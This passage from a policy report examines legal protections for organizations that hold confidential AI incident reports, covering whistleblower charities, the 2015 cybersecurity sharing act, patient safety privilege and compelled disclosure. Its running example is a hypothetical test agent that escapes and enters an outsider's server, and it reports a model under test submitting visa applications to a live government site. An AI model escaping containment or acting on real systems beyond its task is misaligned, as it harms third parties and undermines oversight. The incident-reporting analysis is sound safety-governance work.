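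The first public dispute came within three weeks. Apollo Research had announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six people would spend four months examining training, testing and internal use. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give and said discussions were continuing, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

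Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Access to only one part of one training run could likewise cause Apollo to miss problems that arise elsewhere in development.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published before the program began, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. Transluce's terms provide well for escalation. But evaluators who stay for six weeks can't catch later incidents, and an employee who sees one may find that they have left. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

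### What a charity can do with a tip

Independent charities avoid the company's control, but they have weaknesses of their own.

Independent organizations receive claims they can't verify. An employee may be mistaken, may have seen only part of an event or may have a grievance against a manager. In the OpenAI dispute, a charity that had heard only from the researchers, or only from the company, would have had a coherent account that left out a good deal. Two matching reports are better than one, but colleagues on the same team can share a misunderstanding. A charity should therefore be more willing to question a company than to accuse it publicly.

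Employees may also send more than they should. Someone frightened by a model's advice on building a pathogen might attach the advice as proof, and a small charity is a poor place to store it. It would usually be safer for the charity to ask for a pointer to the evidence, such as the date of the test, the project's name and where the company keeps the logs. An evaluator or official with proper access could then find the evidence, and a thief who broke into the charity would learn much less. The pointer might still identify the employee and would often be confidential itself, so she should send it through her lawyer.

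Most charities would also be too small to carry out investigations. CHIRP, the British aviation charity, can work with a very small staff because employers and the regulator are used to answering its questions. METR and Redwood Research could study the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI let them see its records. If Company A had never agreed to work with a charity, the charity could write to the company but might only receive a denial.

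These limits favor a charity that advises employees, finds them lawyers and passes well-founded concerns to someone who can examine the logs. The charity would need agreements with evaluators or authorities before it received its first serious report, because negotiating access afterward would warn the company that someone had talked.

The safest start for the engineer would be to ask Third Opinion a general question and then see a lawyer. If the lawyer thought the escape pointed to a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, she could report it to California's attorney general with legal protection. If not, she could still press her managers to warn Company B and the server's owner. SB 53 would not protect her if she warned either of them herself.

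## Legal protection for organizations that share

Suppose the engineer persuades her managers, and Company A decides to tell a custodian that its test agent escaped and reached an outsider's server. Before the report goes out, the company's lawyers will want to know who could use it against the company. "Legal protection" can mean at least five things, and a law may provide some but not others.

| Protection | What it guards against |
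|---|---|
| Immunity from suits over sharing | A customer sues because the report revealed its information |
| Antitrust exemption | Officials or rivals treat an exchange among competitors as a cartel |
| Public-records exemption | A journalist or competitor gets the report from a government that received it |
| Limits on regulators' use | An agency penalizes the company for what it volunteered |
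| Privilege | Someone who sues over the escape demands the report and shows it to a jury |

Immunity and privilege provide different protections. If a customer sues Company A for revealing the customer's data in the report, immunity ends the case. If the server's owner sues over the break-in, immunity for sharing does not apply, and only a privilege would keep the report out of the case.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

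The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the main American law on sharing between companies, provides the first four protections within limits, but very little of the fifth. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives an example of the problem Congress wanted to solve. In May 2000, a financial industry sharing body learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, but did not directly alert the agencies concerned. Companies at the time feared that sharing such warnings would expose secrets to competitors or lead to antitrust inquiries and shareholder lawsuits.

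The act covers two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information necessary to describe or identify a threat, such as a security flaw or a method of getting past a security control. A "defensive measure" is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. Any company or private body may share either kind with any other or with the federal government, so a custodian would not need special status to receive it.

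The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* sets the main conditions:

- The sender must have a cybersecurity purpose, meaning that it wants to protect computer systems or the data on them.
- Everyone who handles the information must secure it against unauthorized access.
- Before sharing an indicator, the sender must remove any personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat.
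- Recipients must obey lawful restrictions that the sender places on the information.

The last condition gives legal weight to the Traffic Light Protocol's colors, which otherwise depend on members' agreements. A company that forwarded an AMBER report to the press could lose the act's protection.

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss any suit against a company for sharing or receiving the information if the company meets the act's conditions. Electronic reports to the federal government generally have to go through a Department of Homeland Security system to qualify for this protection. The act creates no duty to share information or to act on a warning. If Company B read Company A's report and ignored it, the act would give nobody new grounds to sue Company B.

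The other protections are narrower than they may appear. Antitrust law allows competitors to exchange indicators, but the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* does not protect boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. Developers that pool information about customers they suspect of copying their models could come close to doing both.

Indicators that reach a government are exempt from public-records requests. Regulators may use them to help write cybersecurity rules, but not to take enforcement action against a company's "lawful activities". That protection may not cover Company A, because its agent entered someone else's computer. The government may also use indicators to prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud. An accidental escape would probably not meet the intent requirements for that crime, but Company A is still in a weaker position than a bank reporting an intruder.

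The act only preserves privilege that a company already has. Under the U.S. Code, sending an indicator to the federal government doesn't waive privilege or trade-secret protection. The act has no such provision for sending one to a private custodian. If Company A's lawyers wrote a confidential analysis of the escape and the company sent it to an exchange, a court might decide that the company had waived privilege.

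### Gaps in coverage for AI

The act does not mention artificial intelligence, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes, but its definitions fit an escaped agent fairly well. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines a cybersecurity threat, roughly, as an action on or through a computer system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm a system's security or data. The definition doesn't require a human attacker or a hostile motive.

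Jailbreaks fit the act less clearly. The act counts a method of defeating a "security control" as an indicator, but it defines such controls as protecting computer systems and their information. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to culture a dangerous bacterium protects people rather than the computer, so the inputs that defeat it may fall outside the act. A jailbreak that makes an agent hand over a customer's files fits the definition much better. The act almost certainly doesn't cover test results showing that a model can help design a pathogen.

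Another reason model copying may not be covered is that the act excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. Companies that copy models on a large scale may use business accounts, whose terms are arguably not consumer terms, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on that argument.

The Department of Homeland Security updated its guidance on the act in November 2025 without mentioning AI, according to CNAS. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a cybersecurity sharing group, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He still wants Congress to update them, for instance by adding attacks that copy models.

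### Lapses and extensions

As of early December 2026, the act is in force, but it will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it. It first expired on September 30, 2025. On November 12, Congress restored it through January 30, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It lapsed again for a few days until a spending bill signed on February 3 renewed it through September (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A further stopgap, reported that September, set the current deadline (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

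Most of those involved want a long extension. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked in November for a ten-year extension, which the House's defense bill includes but the Senate's does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal unless Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a stopgap bill introduced in the House on December 8 includes another short extension.

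Information that companies share while the act is in force stays protected after the act expires. Company A would therefore be safer sending its report on December 10 than on December 12 if Congress let the act expire in between.

Evidence on how much the lapses mattered is mixed. CNAS quotes a legislative staffer's estimate that expiry might cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent. But Daniel, who co-wrote the CNAS article, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Established members have contracts and habits that keep them sharing, so the experience of Daniel's group may not reflect what a new AI exchange would face.

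Legal protection alone does not seem to produce much sharing either. Participation in the government's Automated Indicator Sharing service fell sharply after 2020, even though the act was still in force.

### A new council for infrastructure

The act protects certain information, but companies and officials also need somewhere to discuss it. For nearly two decades they used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, whose meetings were exempt from the federal law that generally requires advisory committees to hold public meetings and open their records. Geller (2026), in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*, reports that the Trump administration abolished the council's framework in 2025, which angered infrastructure operators. The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, followed in July 2026. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical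 Infrastructure Security*, writes that it is meant to expand information sharing and strengthen coordination between government and industry.

Critics fairly complain that a council like this leaves companies' legal exposure unresolved. Closing a meeting to the public does not give anyone immunity from lawsuits or make the discussion privileged. If Company A described its agent's escape at a closed meeting, it would still need the 2015 act to protect the technical details. The act would probably not cover an executive's account of why nobody had been watching the agent.

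### The patient safety privilege

In American health care, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects error reports that hospitals and other providers send to patient safety organizations, which are usually private. An organization qualifies by certifying to a federal health agency that it meets the law's criteria. Health insurers cannot qualify, presumably because hospitals would hesitate to report mistakes to the companies that pay them.

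Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug. She describes the error in the hospital's patient safety evaluation system, an internal process for collecting material to send to a patient safety organization. The hospital sends her report to the organization, which compares it with reports from other hospitals and advises on how to prevent similar errors. Her report and the organization's analysis become "patient safety work product".

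If the patient sues, the hospital can refuse to hand over this work product, and the patient cannot use it as evidence. Regulators generally cannot obtain it either. One narrow exception allows its use in a criminal case if a judge first examines it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses work product that identifies a patient, provider or reporter can be fined.

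The patient can still get the medical record, which shows the dose, and can question the nurse about what happened. The privilege does not cover original records or information the hospital keeps separately from its reporting system. Sending a copy of the medical record to the patient safety organization does not make the record privileged.

The law also forbids providers from punishing an employee for reporting in good faith, even if she reports directly to the patient safety organization. The engineer at Company A has no such protection for reporting to a private body.

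### How state courts narrowed the privilege

Hospitals must also keep and file records under state law, and patients have argued that the privilege should not cover these. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the estate of a patient who died after elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital wanted a surgical nurse's incident report. The hospital refused because the report was in its patient safety evaluation system. Kentucky's Supreme Court held that the hospital could not use the system to shield information that state rules required it to record. It sent the case back for the trial judge to examine the report privately and decide what the estate could have.

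Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the same court gave hospitals more certainty by ruling that a hospital that met its state recordkeeping duties could keep the rest of its safety material private. If it had not met them, a judge could look through the material for the missing information.

Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). A 2004 amendment to the state constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents. The family of a woman who had suffered a severe neurological injury asked for such records, and the hospital withheld some as patient safety work product. The court held that records required by state law were not privileged and that the federal act did not override the amendment.

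Under these rulings, the more events the law requires a company to record, the fewer reports a privilege of this kind will cover. AI policy is moving toward more mandatory reporting. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process. If near misses became reportable too, a court that followed the Kentucky and Florida rulings could let plaintiffs see reports that companies had written for a custodian.

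Congress could prevent this by writing the privilege differently. A 2022 law on mandatory reporting of cyberattacks against critical infrastructure keeps the reports and any documents made solely to prepare them out of court, but the company's other records remain available. An AI law could do the same for reports to a private custodian, although this would give plaintiffs less than they got in Kentucky and Florida.

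### The privilege's effect on safety

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2019 that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those hospitals, 80 percent thought the organization's feedback had helped prevent further errors.

The survey recorded hospitals' opinions, so it couldn't show whether patients suffered less harm, and how many injuries the privilege has prevented remains unknown. The privilege also isn't the only reason hospitals participate, because federal rules require larger hospitals that want contracts with insurers in the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces to work with a patient safety organization or adopt an approved alternative. Still, the evidence suggests that a private body can collect candid reports under a privilege and that hospitals find its analysis useful.

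### Protection for Company A's report

The table compares how the 2015 act and a hypothetical AI privilege modeled on the patient safety law would treat each kind of material in Company A's file on the escape.

| Material | Does the 2015 act protect sharing it? | Could the server's owner demand it in a lawsuit now? | Could the owner demand it under the new privilege? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs of the agent's actions | Only the parts that describe the threat | Yes | Yes |
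| Description of how the agent got out, written for the custodian | Probably | Probably | No |
| Recommended change to the test setup, written for the custodian | Probably, as a defensive measure | Probably | No |
| Analysis of why managers accepted weak network controls, written for the custodian | Probably not | Probably, unless another privilege applies | No |
| Incident report that state law requires | Only the parts that describe the threat | Probably | Probably |

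The analysis of the managers' decisions is the most useful part for Company B, which could be about to make the same mistake. It is also the part a plaintiff would most want to use in court. The 2015 act gives Company A a reason to send the agent's traces and leave out the analysis.

The act's other protections would provide limited help. The antitrust exemption would let Company A send the technical details to five rivals, but would not cover a side discussion of when each company planned to launch its next model. The public-records exemption would matter only if the report reached a government. The limit on regulators would protect lawful choices, but perhaps not the entry into the server. An agency might also get the same facts by demanding the original logs from Company A.

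When an AI agent escapes onto someone else's server, the owner may not know and so would have no reason to sue. Even the strongest privilege for the developer's report would not help that owner. A new law could protect developers only if they warn anyone whose system their agent entered. This condition would discourage some reports, but without it, a company could report an escape to a custodian without telling the person it had put at risk.

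### Does protection reward carelessness?

The risk of lawsuits gives companies a financial reason to be careful, and any legal protection for sharing information may weaken it. The size of that effect depends on whether the law protects only the report itself or also excuses the company from liability for the harm the report describes.

Suppose better network controls would cost a developer $2 million and cut the chance of a damaging escape from 3% to 1%. If an escape would cause $200 million of harm and victims always recovered it in court, the controls would reduce the developer's expected liability by $4 million, so it would buy them. Immunity for the harm would reduce that saving to zero. A privilege for the report would only make the harm harder to prove. If the privilege lowered victims' chance of winning from 80% to 60%, the saving would fall from $3.2 million to $2.4 million, and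 the controls would still be worth buying. They would no longer be worth buying if victims won less than half the time.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a privilege needs good records outside the report. Victims can win without the report if the developer must keep its logs and hand them over, but if it can delete them after writing a privileged account, the privilege works much like immunity.

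Supporters of safe harbors generally accept such limits. Kolt and colleagues propose protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, as distinct from liability for an accident. Aviation's penalty waiver excludes accidents and crimes. In its review of a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harms as the framework's backstop, with "no blanket safe harbor".

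One version of the cybersecurity bill, in the Cyber Policy Portal's database, would have allowed lawsuits over gross negligence or willful misconduct in activities the bill authorized. The liability section that Congress enacted has no such exception. An AI law should probably include one, so that a developer who recklessly shares other people's private data cannot claim immunity.

GovAI proposes combining safe-harbor trials with mandatory reporting of near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, and checks that developers have fixed what went wrong. This is sensible because the other duties preserve much of the pressure that a safe harbor might remove. But lawmakers would have to specify whether a mandatory near-miss report could still be privileged, or they would invite the same legal dispute that hospitals had in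 Kentucky.

A pilot is also the right way to start because nobody knows how many reports a safe harbor would add. Some companies already report without one. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Since the government was the affected party and could have traced the applications, the case is weak evidence of whether companies would report an escape that no outsider has noticed.

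To judge whether a pilot program had worked, independent evaluators could search developers' logs for near misses and check what share the developers had already reported. As in aviation, a count of reports would not be enough. If the share rose from 30% before the program to 70% during it, and the evaluators had searched equally hard both times, it would be reasonable to credit the safe harbor with part of the increase.

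## When a government compels a custodian to hand over its data

Suppose Company A has sent a private custodian its report on the escaped agent, and a federal prosecutor later opens an investigation into AI agents that broke into other people's computers. The prosecutor can demand the report even though nobody suspects the custodian of a crime, because American law treats a private organization that holds evidence much like any other witness. Private status usually gives the custodian a chance to object before it hands anything over, but no general right to refuse.

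The prosecutor could also get the original logs from Company A, but only after learning that there was something to ask Company A about. The prosecutor could learn this about every member at once from a custodian's archive.

### Five American powers

The table gives the usual rules for the main powers that could reach a custodian.

| Power | Who issues it | What the issuer must show | Can the custodian challenge it first? | Can the custodian tell the source? |
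|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand jury subpoena | A federal prosecutor, in the grand jury's name | Nothing in advance; possible relevance, if challenged | Yes | Usually |
| Administrative subpoena | A government agency | A purpose its statute allows, and relevance | Yes | Usually, but some statutes allow secrecy |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause that the place holds evidence of a crime | No | Usually, after the search |
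| Congressional subpoena | A committee of Congress | A connection to the committee's work | Rarely in court | Yes |
| Defense Production Act demand | The president or a delegate | A need for the information to carry out the act | Yes, when the government asks a court to enforce it | Usually |

Administrative subpoenas are the easiest tool for an agency to use early in an inquiry. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), they do not ordinarily require probable cause, they reach people who are not targets of the inquiry, and they can often require those people to keep quiet. According to the Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* (2012), courts must enforce such a subpoena in a criminal investigation if it meets the statute's requirements and is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The rules vary so much that a Department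 of Justice survey described them agency by agency. State attorneys general have similar powers, and Alabama's attorney general used such a power against OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach.

A search warrant requires more evidence but leaves the custodian less time. Agents arrive and take the material, perhaps copying a whole server to find one file, and the custodian can object only afterward. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed such a search of a student newspaper that nobody suspected of a crime. Congress then restricted searches for material that people hold for publication, but that protection is poorly suited to a confidential report that the custodian never meant to publish.

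The Congressional Research Service (2021) told a House panel that every standing committee of Congress can issue subpoenas, and that a recipient must comply unless a valid and overriding privilege or other legal justification applies. The documents need only be "pertinent to the committee's functions" (Congressional Research Service, *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*). Courts will seldom block a committee's subpoena in advance, so a custodian has to negotiate, or refuse and risk contempt, which Congress can use to coerce or punish (Garvey, 2017, *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*). Committees can also publish what they receive, which may be a greater danger than prosecution if a file describes how a model could help someone design a pathogen.

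The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, gives the president broad power over industry for national defense, including the power to demand records needed to carry out the act. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*), and President Trump revoked the underlying order a year later. Congress extended most of the act only through September 30, 2026, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) does not list the section on demanding information among the few permanent ones. In October the administration was still directing the act's money to energy projects (Roll Call, 2026, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*). Funding can continue after the act's powers expire, so a custodian that receives a demand should first check whether Congress has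 renewed the section on demanding information.

### Powers limited to certain industries

Some of the most secretive national-security powers do not apply to an ordinary archive. The FBI can issue national security letters without a judge's approval, but only to communications providers, financial institutions and credit bureaus, and it usually bans recipients from telling anyone. It can use the letters to get names and billing records from a communications provider, but not the content of messages. The government can issue surveillance directives under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act only to electronic communication service providers. Other intelligence powers are not limited to certain types of organization. A special court can authorize a search of any premises that a foreign power or its agent uses, though a safety custodian's premises would rarely qualify.

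A custodian could unintentionally become a communications provider if it ran a chat system for its members, as FS-ISAC does. Its email and cloud companies almost certainly are communications providers. Officials could serve one of them with a warrant and a court order not to tell the custodian, which might then not find out for months. The custodian should therefore encrypt its files before they reach such a company and keep the keys itself.

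### The British rule for confidential records

England and Wales give a custodian more protection at the start of a criminal investigation than the United States does. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, records that people acquire through their work and hold in confidence are "special procedure material". To get them, police must normally persuade a judge that there are reasonable grounds to believe a serious offense has occurred, that the material is likely to be of substantial value, that other methods have failed or would fail, and that disclosure is in the public interest. The custodian can attend the hearing and argue against disclosure. An American prosecutor can issue a grand jury subpoena without showing that any of these four conditions is met.

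A British custodian could still lose, and it is not allowed to destroy the material once it has notice of the application. Regulators and intelligence agencies have separate powers, which are subject to different legal tests.

### The Belfast Project

In 2001, Boston College began the Belfast Project, which recorded former paramilitaries' memories of the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland that started in the late 1960s. Journalist Ed Moloney proposed and directed the project. Anthony McIntyre, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), interviewed 26 people from the republican side. By the end, the archive covered 41 people, including 14 members of Protestant paramilitary groups.

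Participants were not to reveal the project's existence without the college's permission. Codes replaced their names, and only Moloney and the librarian, Robert O'Neill, were to have the key. The leaders decided that Belfast was too dangerous a place for the recordings, so they kept them in a restricted room of a library in Massachusetts.

Before the project began, O'Neill warned Moloney that he could not guarantee the college would be able to defy a court order. Moloney's contract therefore required him to promise confidentiality only "to the extent American law allows". The agreements interviewees signed left those words out, as Chief Judge Lynch recounts in *In re Request from the United Kingdom* (2012). They restricted access until the interviewee's death and added that "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me".

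In 2010 Moloney published a book based on interviews with two participants who had since died, Brendan Hughes and David Ervine. News reports revealed that Dolours Price, who was still alive, had spoken to the researchers and admitted involvement in the murder and disappearance of four people. One victim was Jean McConville, a mother whom the IRA had abducted and killed in 1972.

British authorities asked the United States for help under a treaty on criminal investigations. In May 2011, an American official served subpoenas for the interviews with Hughes and Price. The college handed over Hughes's interviews, because his agreement no longer restricted them, and contested the subpoena for Price's. A second set of subpoenas in August demanded every interview with information about McConville's abduction or death, so investigators no longer needed to know who had talked.

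A district judge refused to quash the subpoenas but agreed to read the interviews privately. He ordered the release of Price's interviews, and the college did not appeal. He also ordered the release of 85 of the more than 170 other interviews.

Moloney and McIntyre brought their own case and lost. Lynch held that the treaty gave private parties no right to block a request. She also relied on *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), in which the Supreme Court held that reporters who had promised confidentiality still had to answer a grand jury's questions. She reasoned that researchers could not have a stronger claim than reporters. Judge Juan Torruella reluctantly agreed with the result, writing that the Constitution gives researchers some protection, even if it was not enough here.

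The college did better with its own appeal over the 85 interviews. The government argued that courts could not review whether material was relevant to a subpoena under the treaty. Torruella (2013), in *In re Request from the United Kingdom*, rejected that argument because accepting it would have turned judges into "rubber stamps". He also found that most of the interviews had nothing to do with McConville. Two of the 42 interviews given by a participant coded as Z were relevant. The court cut the number of interviews to be released from 85 to 11.

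The code did not hide Z's identity for long, because in those recordings he mentioned a divorce, a brother called Billy and time in prison with the politician Gerry Adams, and repeatedly called himself "Ivor". Prosecutors in Belfast charged Ivor Bell with soliciting McConville's murder. Northern Ireland's courts had rejected earlier challenges to using the tapes, according to *Belfast Project*, an account on the legal blog Letters Blogatory. But in *R v Ivor Bell*, the trial judge, O'Hara (2019), excluded them. He reasoned that Bell might have felt free to lie or settle scores because he believed nobody would check his words while he was alive, and that McIntyre had his own agenda. The jury acquitted Bell at the judge's direction.

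#### What the promise lacked

The promise had no legal force against a court, because a college and an interviewee cannot create a privilege by contract. Congress could have created such a privilege, as it did for patient safety reports.

The agreement also misled the interviewees into taking a risk that the librarian had understood from the start. Lynch noted that a truthful agreement would not have stopped the subpoenas, but people could at least have decided to stay silent. Many would have done so, and O'Neill doubted that any paramilitary would have taken part without the assurances. A custodian that is honest about the law should therefore expect to receive less data.

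Nobody set up the committee that was supposed to supervise the project, and a history professor who raised concerns in about 2001 about the interviewing said he was "frozen out". The Irish Times' *Ivor Bell found not guilty of soliciting murder of Jean McConville* reported that by the time of the trial the professor was calling the project "a model of how not to do oral history". The project's leaders also published material from the archive while most of its contributors were alive, so the police learned that it existed. An AI custodian takes a similar but smaller risk whenever it issues a bulletin based on confidential reports.

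Few reasons for disclosure are as strong as a murder investigation, so a court might be more sympathetic to a custodian that withholds data about an escaped AI agent that hurt nobody. But the custodian can't count on this, because in *Branzburg* the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not excuse a reporter from testifying to a grand jury about two people he had watched make hashish.

### Becoming an arm of the state

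A custodian can also work so closely with law enforcement that courts treat it as part of the government. In 2013, AOL's software found that the digital fingerprint of an image attached to Walter Ackerman's email matched that of a known child sexual abuse image. As the law required, AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private nonprofit. An analyst there opened the email without a warrant, viewed all four attachments and alerted the police.

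Ackerman argued that this was an illegal search. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private parties, so he could win only if the center was a governmental entity or the government's agent. Gorsuch (2016), in *United States v. Ackerman*, found that it was a governmental entity, because of its functions and its ties to the state:

- Federal law required the center to run a tipline and forward every report to federal law enforcement.
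- Internet companies had to report to the center, and to preserve evidence once it confirmed receipt.
- The center could knowingly receive and view images that would expose anyone else to prosecution.
- As much as 75 percent of its budget, apart from donated goods and services, came from the federal government.
- Almost a quarter of its board represented government agencies or law enforcement, and the FBI and other agencies had offices in its building.

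Gorsuch wrote that even if the center was not a governmental entity, it had acted as the government's agent, because Congress knew of and accepted the center's actions and the center intended to help the police.

The search might still have been lawful under a second rule, which lets officials repeat a search that a private party has already carried out, as long as they learn essentially nothing more. But AOL's staff had never opened the email, and its software had matched only one of the four images, so the analyst's search went further than AOL's. According to Courthouse News, Gorsuch was confident that police could easily get warrants in such cases. A law professor writing in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tenth Circuit* found part of the opinion puzzling and thought it had far-reaching implications.

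The Tenth Circuit still upheld Ackerman's conviction in *United States v. Ackerman* (2020). It allowed the evidence because the center had relied in good faith on the statutes, and in 2013 no court had yet held that the center was governmental. A similar body would find it harder to claim good faith now, at least in the six states where the 2016 ruling is binding.

#### Consequences for an AI custodian

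The ruling would hardly affect Company A's report about its own agent, because the company chose to send its own records. Data about users is more sensitive. Suppose a developer's filter flags a customer's conversation about culturing a dangerous bacterium, and the developer forwards it unread. If the custodian resembled the center, an analyst who opened the conversation might be carrying out a government search, and the customer could later try to exclude the evidence. The custodian could avoid much of the problem by asking the developer to have an employee read the conversation first, or by leaving it unopened until police had a warrant. Courts have not settled how far the Fourth Amendment protects messages that people entrust to a company, and Gorsuch left that question open for email.

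The effect on trust could be broader. Someone designing an AI custodian might want mandatory reporting to it, legal permission to hold dangerous material, steady federal money and officials on its board. Each would make the custodian more useful, and together they would make it closely resemble the center. No single feature decided the case, so hosting a liaison officer would not by itself make a sharing body governmental. But a developer or employee who chose a private custodian to avoid the state would probably lose confidence in it well before a court found it governmental. Planned alerts to government would further reduce that confidence, although a narrow duty to report imminent danger would do so much less than a duty to forward everything.

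### Defenses

A custodian's most reliable defense is to collect less, because it cannot be forced to hand over data it does not have. AIWI's Third Opinion service goes furthest by asking employees to leave out confidential details. A custodian that looks for patterns across companies cannot do that, but it can leave the raw logs with the developer and keep only a description of what went wrong. An investigator would then have to get the logs from the developer, who would at least have a chance to object.

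Deleting reports early limits how much data a government can obtain with a single demand. A custodian that receives r reports a month and deletes each one after T months holds about rT reports at any time. At ten reports a month, it would hold about 30 under a three-month limit and 120 under a one-year limit.

The drawback is that it may delete a report before a related one arrives. Suppose related reports come six months apart on average, with waiting times that follow an exponential distribution. The chance that the second arrives before the custodian deletes the first is

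1 − e^(−T/6).

That is 39% with a three-month limit and 86% with a one-year limit. A sensible compromise is to delete names within weeks and keep the technical description longer, much as NASA does with pilots' reports. The case of Z shows that someone must also check the description for clues to identity.

Deletion protects a custodian only if it is routine. Destroying a file to keep it from an investigation is a serious crime, even if no subpoena has arrived yet. The custodian needs a written deletion schedule, followed from its first day, and must stop deleting relevant files once it receives a demand or expects one. The preservation demand that state attorneys general sent OpenAI shows how early this duty can begin. Splitting the encryption keys among several organizations would add another obstacle to compelled disclosure, although a court could order the holders to cooperate.

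Notifying sources of a demand for their data lets them object for themselves. Company A could ask a judge to protect its trade secrets, and an employee could hire a lawyer before investigators called. A custodian should promise notice "unless the law forbids it", because it may face a secrecy order. A service that stores no contact details also cannot warn a source who has stopped checking for messages. Notice does not give sources a right to refuse, and Moloney and McIntyre lost their challenge even though they knew about the subpoenas.

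Transparency reports list how many demands an organization has received and how it responded, so sources can check whether it resists. They work poorly for secret demands because federal law lets recipients of national security letters publish their numbers only in ranges. The smallest range allowed is 0 to 99, so a small custodian that had received one letter would publish the same figure as one that had received none. A custodian can usually give exact numbers for ordinary subpoenas, but it should also say how many reports from its archive it disclosed, because one subpoena could cover all of them.

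A litigation budget had the clearest result of any defense in the Belfast case. By appealing, Boston College kept 74 of the 85 contested interviews out of investigators' hands. But it did not challenge the order on Price's interviews, and critics thought it had done too little. McIntyre's wife, Carrie Twomey, wrote that the college "had a duty to fight much harder", as quoted in The Heights, a student newspaper there. Before the first demand arrives, a custodian should set money aside and decide which orders it will appeal, because an organization in the middle of an expensive case has a strong reason to settle.

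### Pressure without a legal demand

Officials can also get data without issuing an order. An agency that pays for most of a custodian's work might informally ask to see a file just before deciding on next year's grant or contract. The custodian may lawfully refuse, but it could lose that funding, and it has no order to challenge in court.

Frontier developers already face this kind of pressure. In February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum in a dispute about government use of AI, and the Defense Production Act was part of the discussion (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Later that year, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and member of the White House's AI task force, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil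 Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Both disputes involved companies that might belong to a custodian, though neither concerned a custodian itself.

A custodian can depend on a funder's money without giving the funder access to its data, as CHIRP's arrangement with the British aviation regulator shows. An AI custodian could bar funders from its database in its grant agreements, refuse to release any report without a legal order or the source's consent, and publish a count of informal requests. A custodian that regularly gave in to such requests would also risk being treated in law as the government's agent. Gorsuch relied on an earlier Supreme Court case in which the government's encouragement of drug testing had been enough to make private railroads its agents.

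Requiring a member's consent before governments see its information protects the custodian better than it protects the member. If an AI custodian adopted this rule from FS-ISAC, an official who wanted Company A's report could threaten Company A's export licenses to get its consent, instead of pressuring the custodian.

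## Placing the custodian abroad or under a treaty

A custodian could also try to escape a government's demands by keeping its files in another country. The Belfast Project kept its recordings at Boston College, and British police still obtained some of them with American help. But an archive abroad can have much stronger legal protection than Boston College had, depending on what kind of organization runs it.

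### A charity, a host agreement or a treaty

Registering a charity abroad is the easiest option and gives the least protection. If the custodian were an ordinary charity in Geneva, American agents could not search its office, and an American prosecutor would normally have to ask the Swiss authorities for help. But Swiss police and courts would have the same powers over it as over any other charity there.

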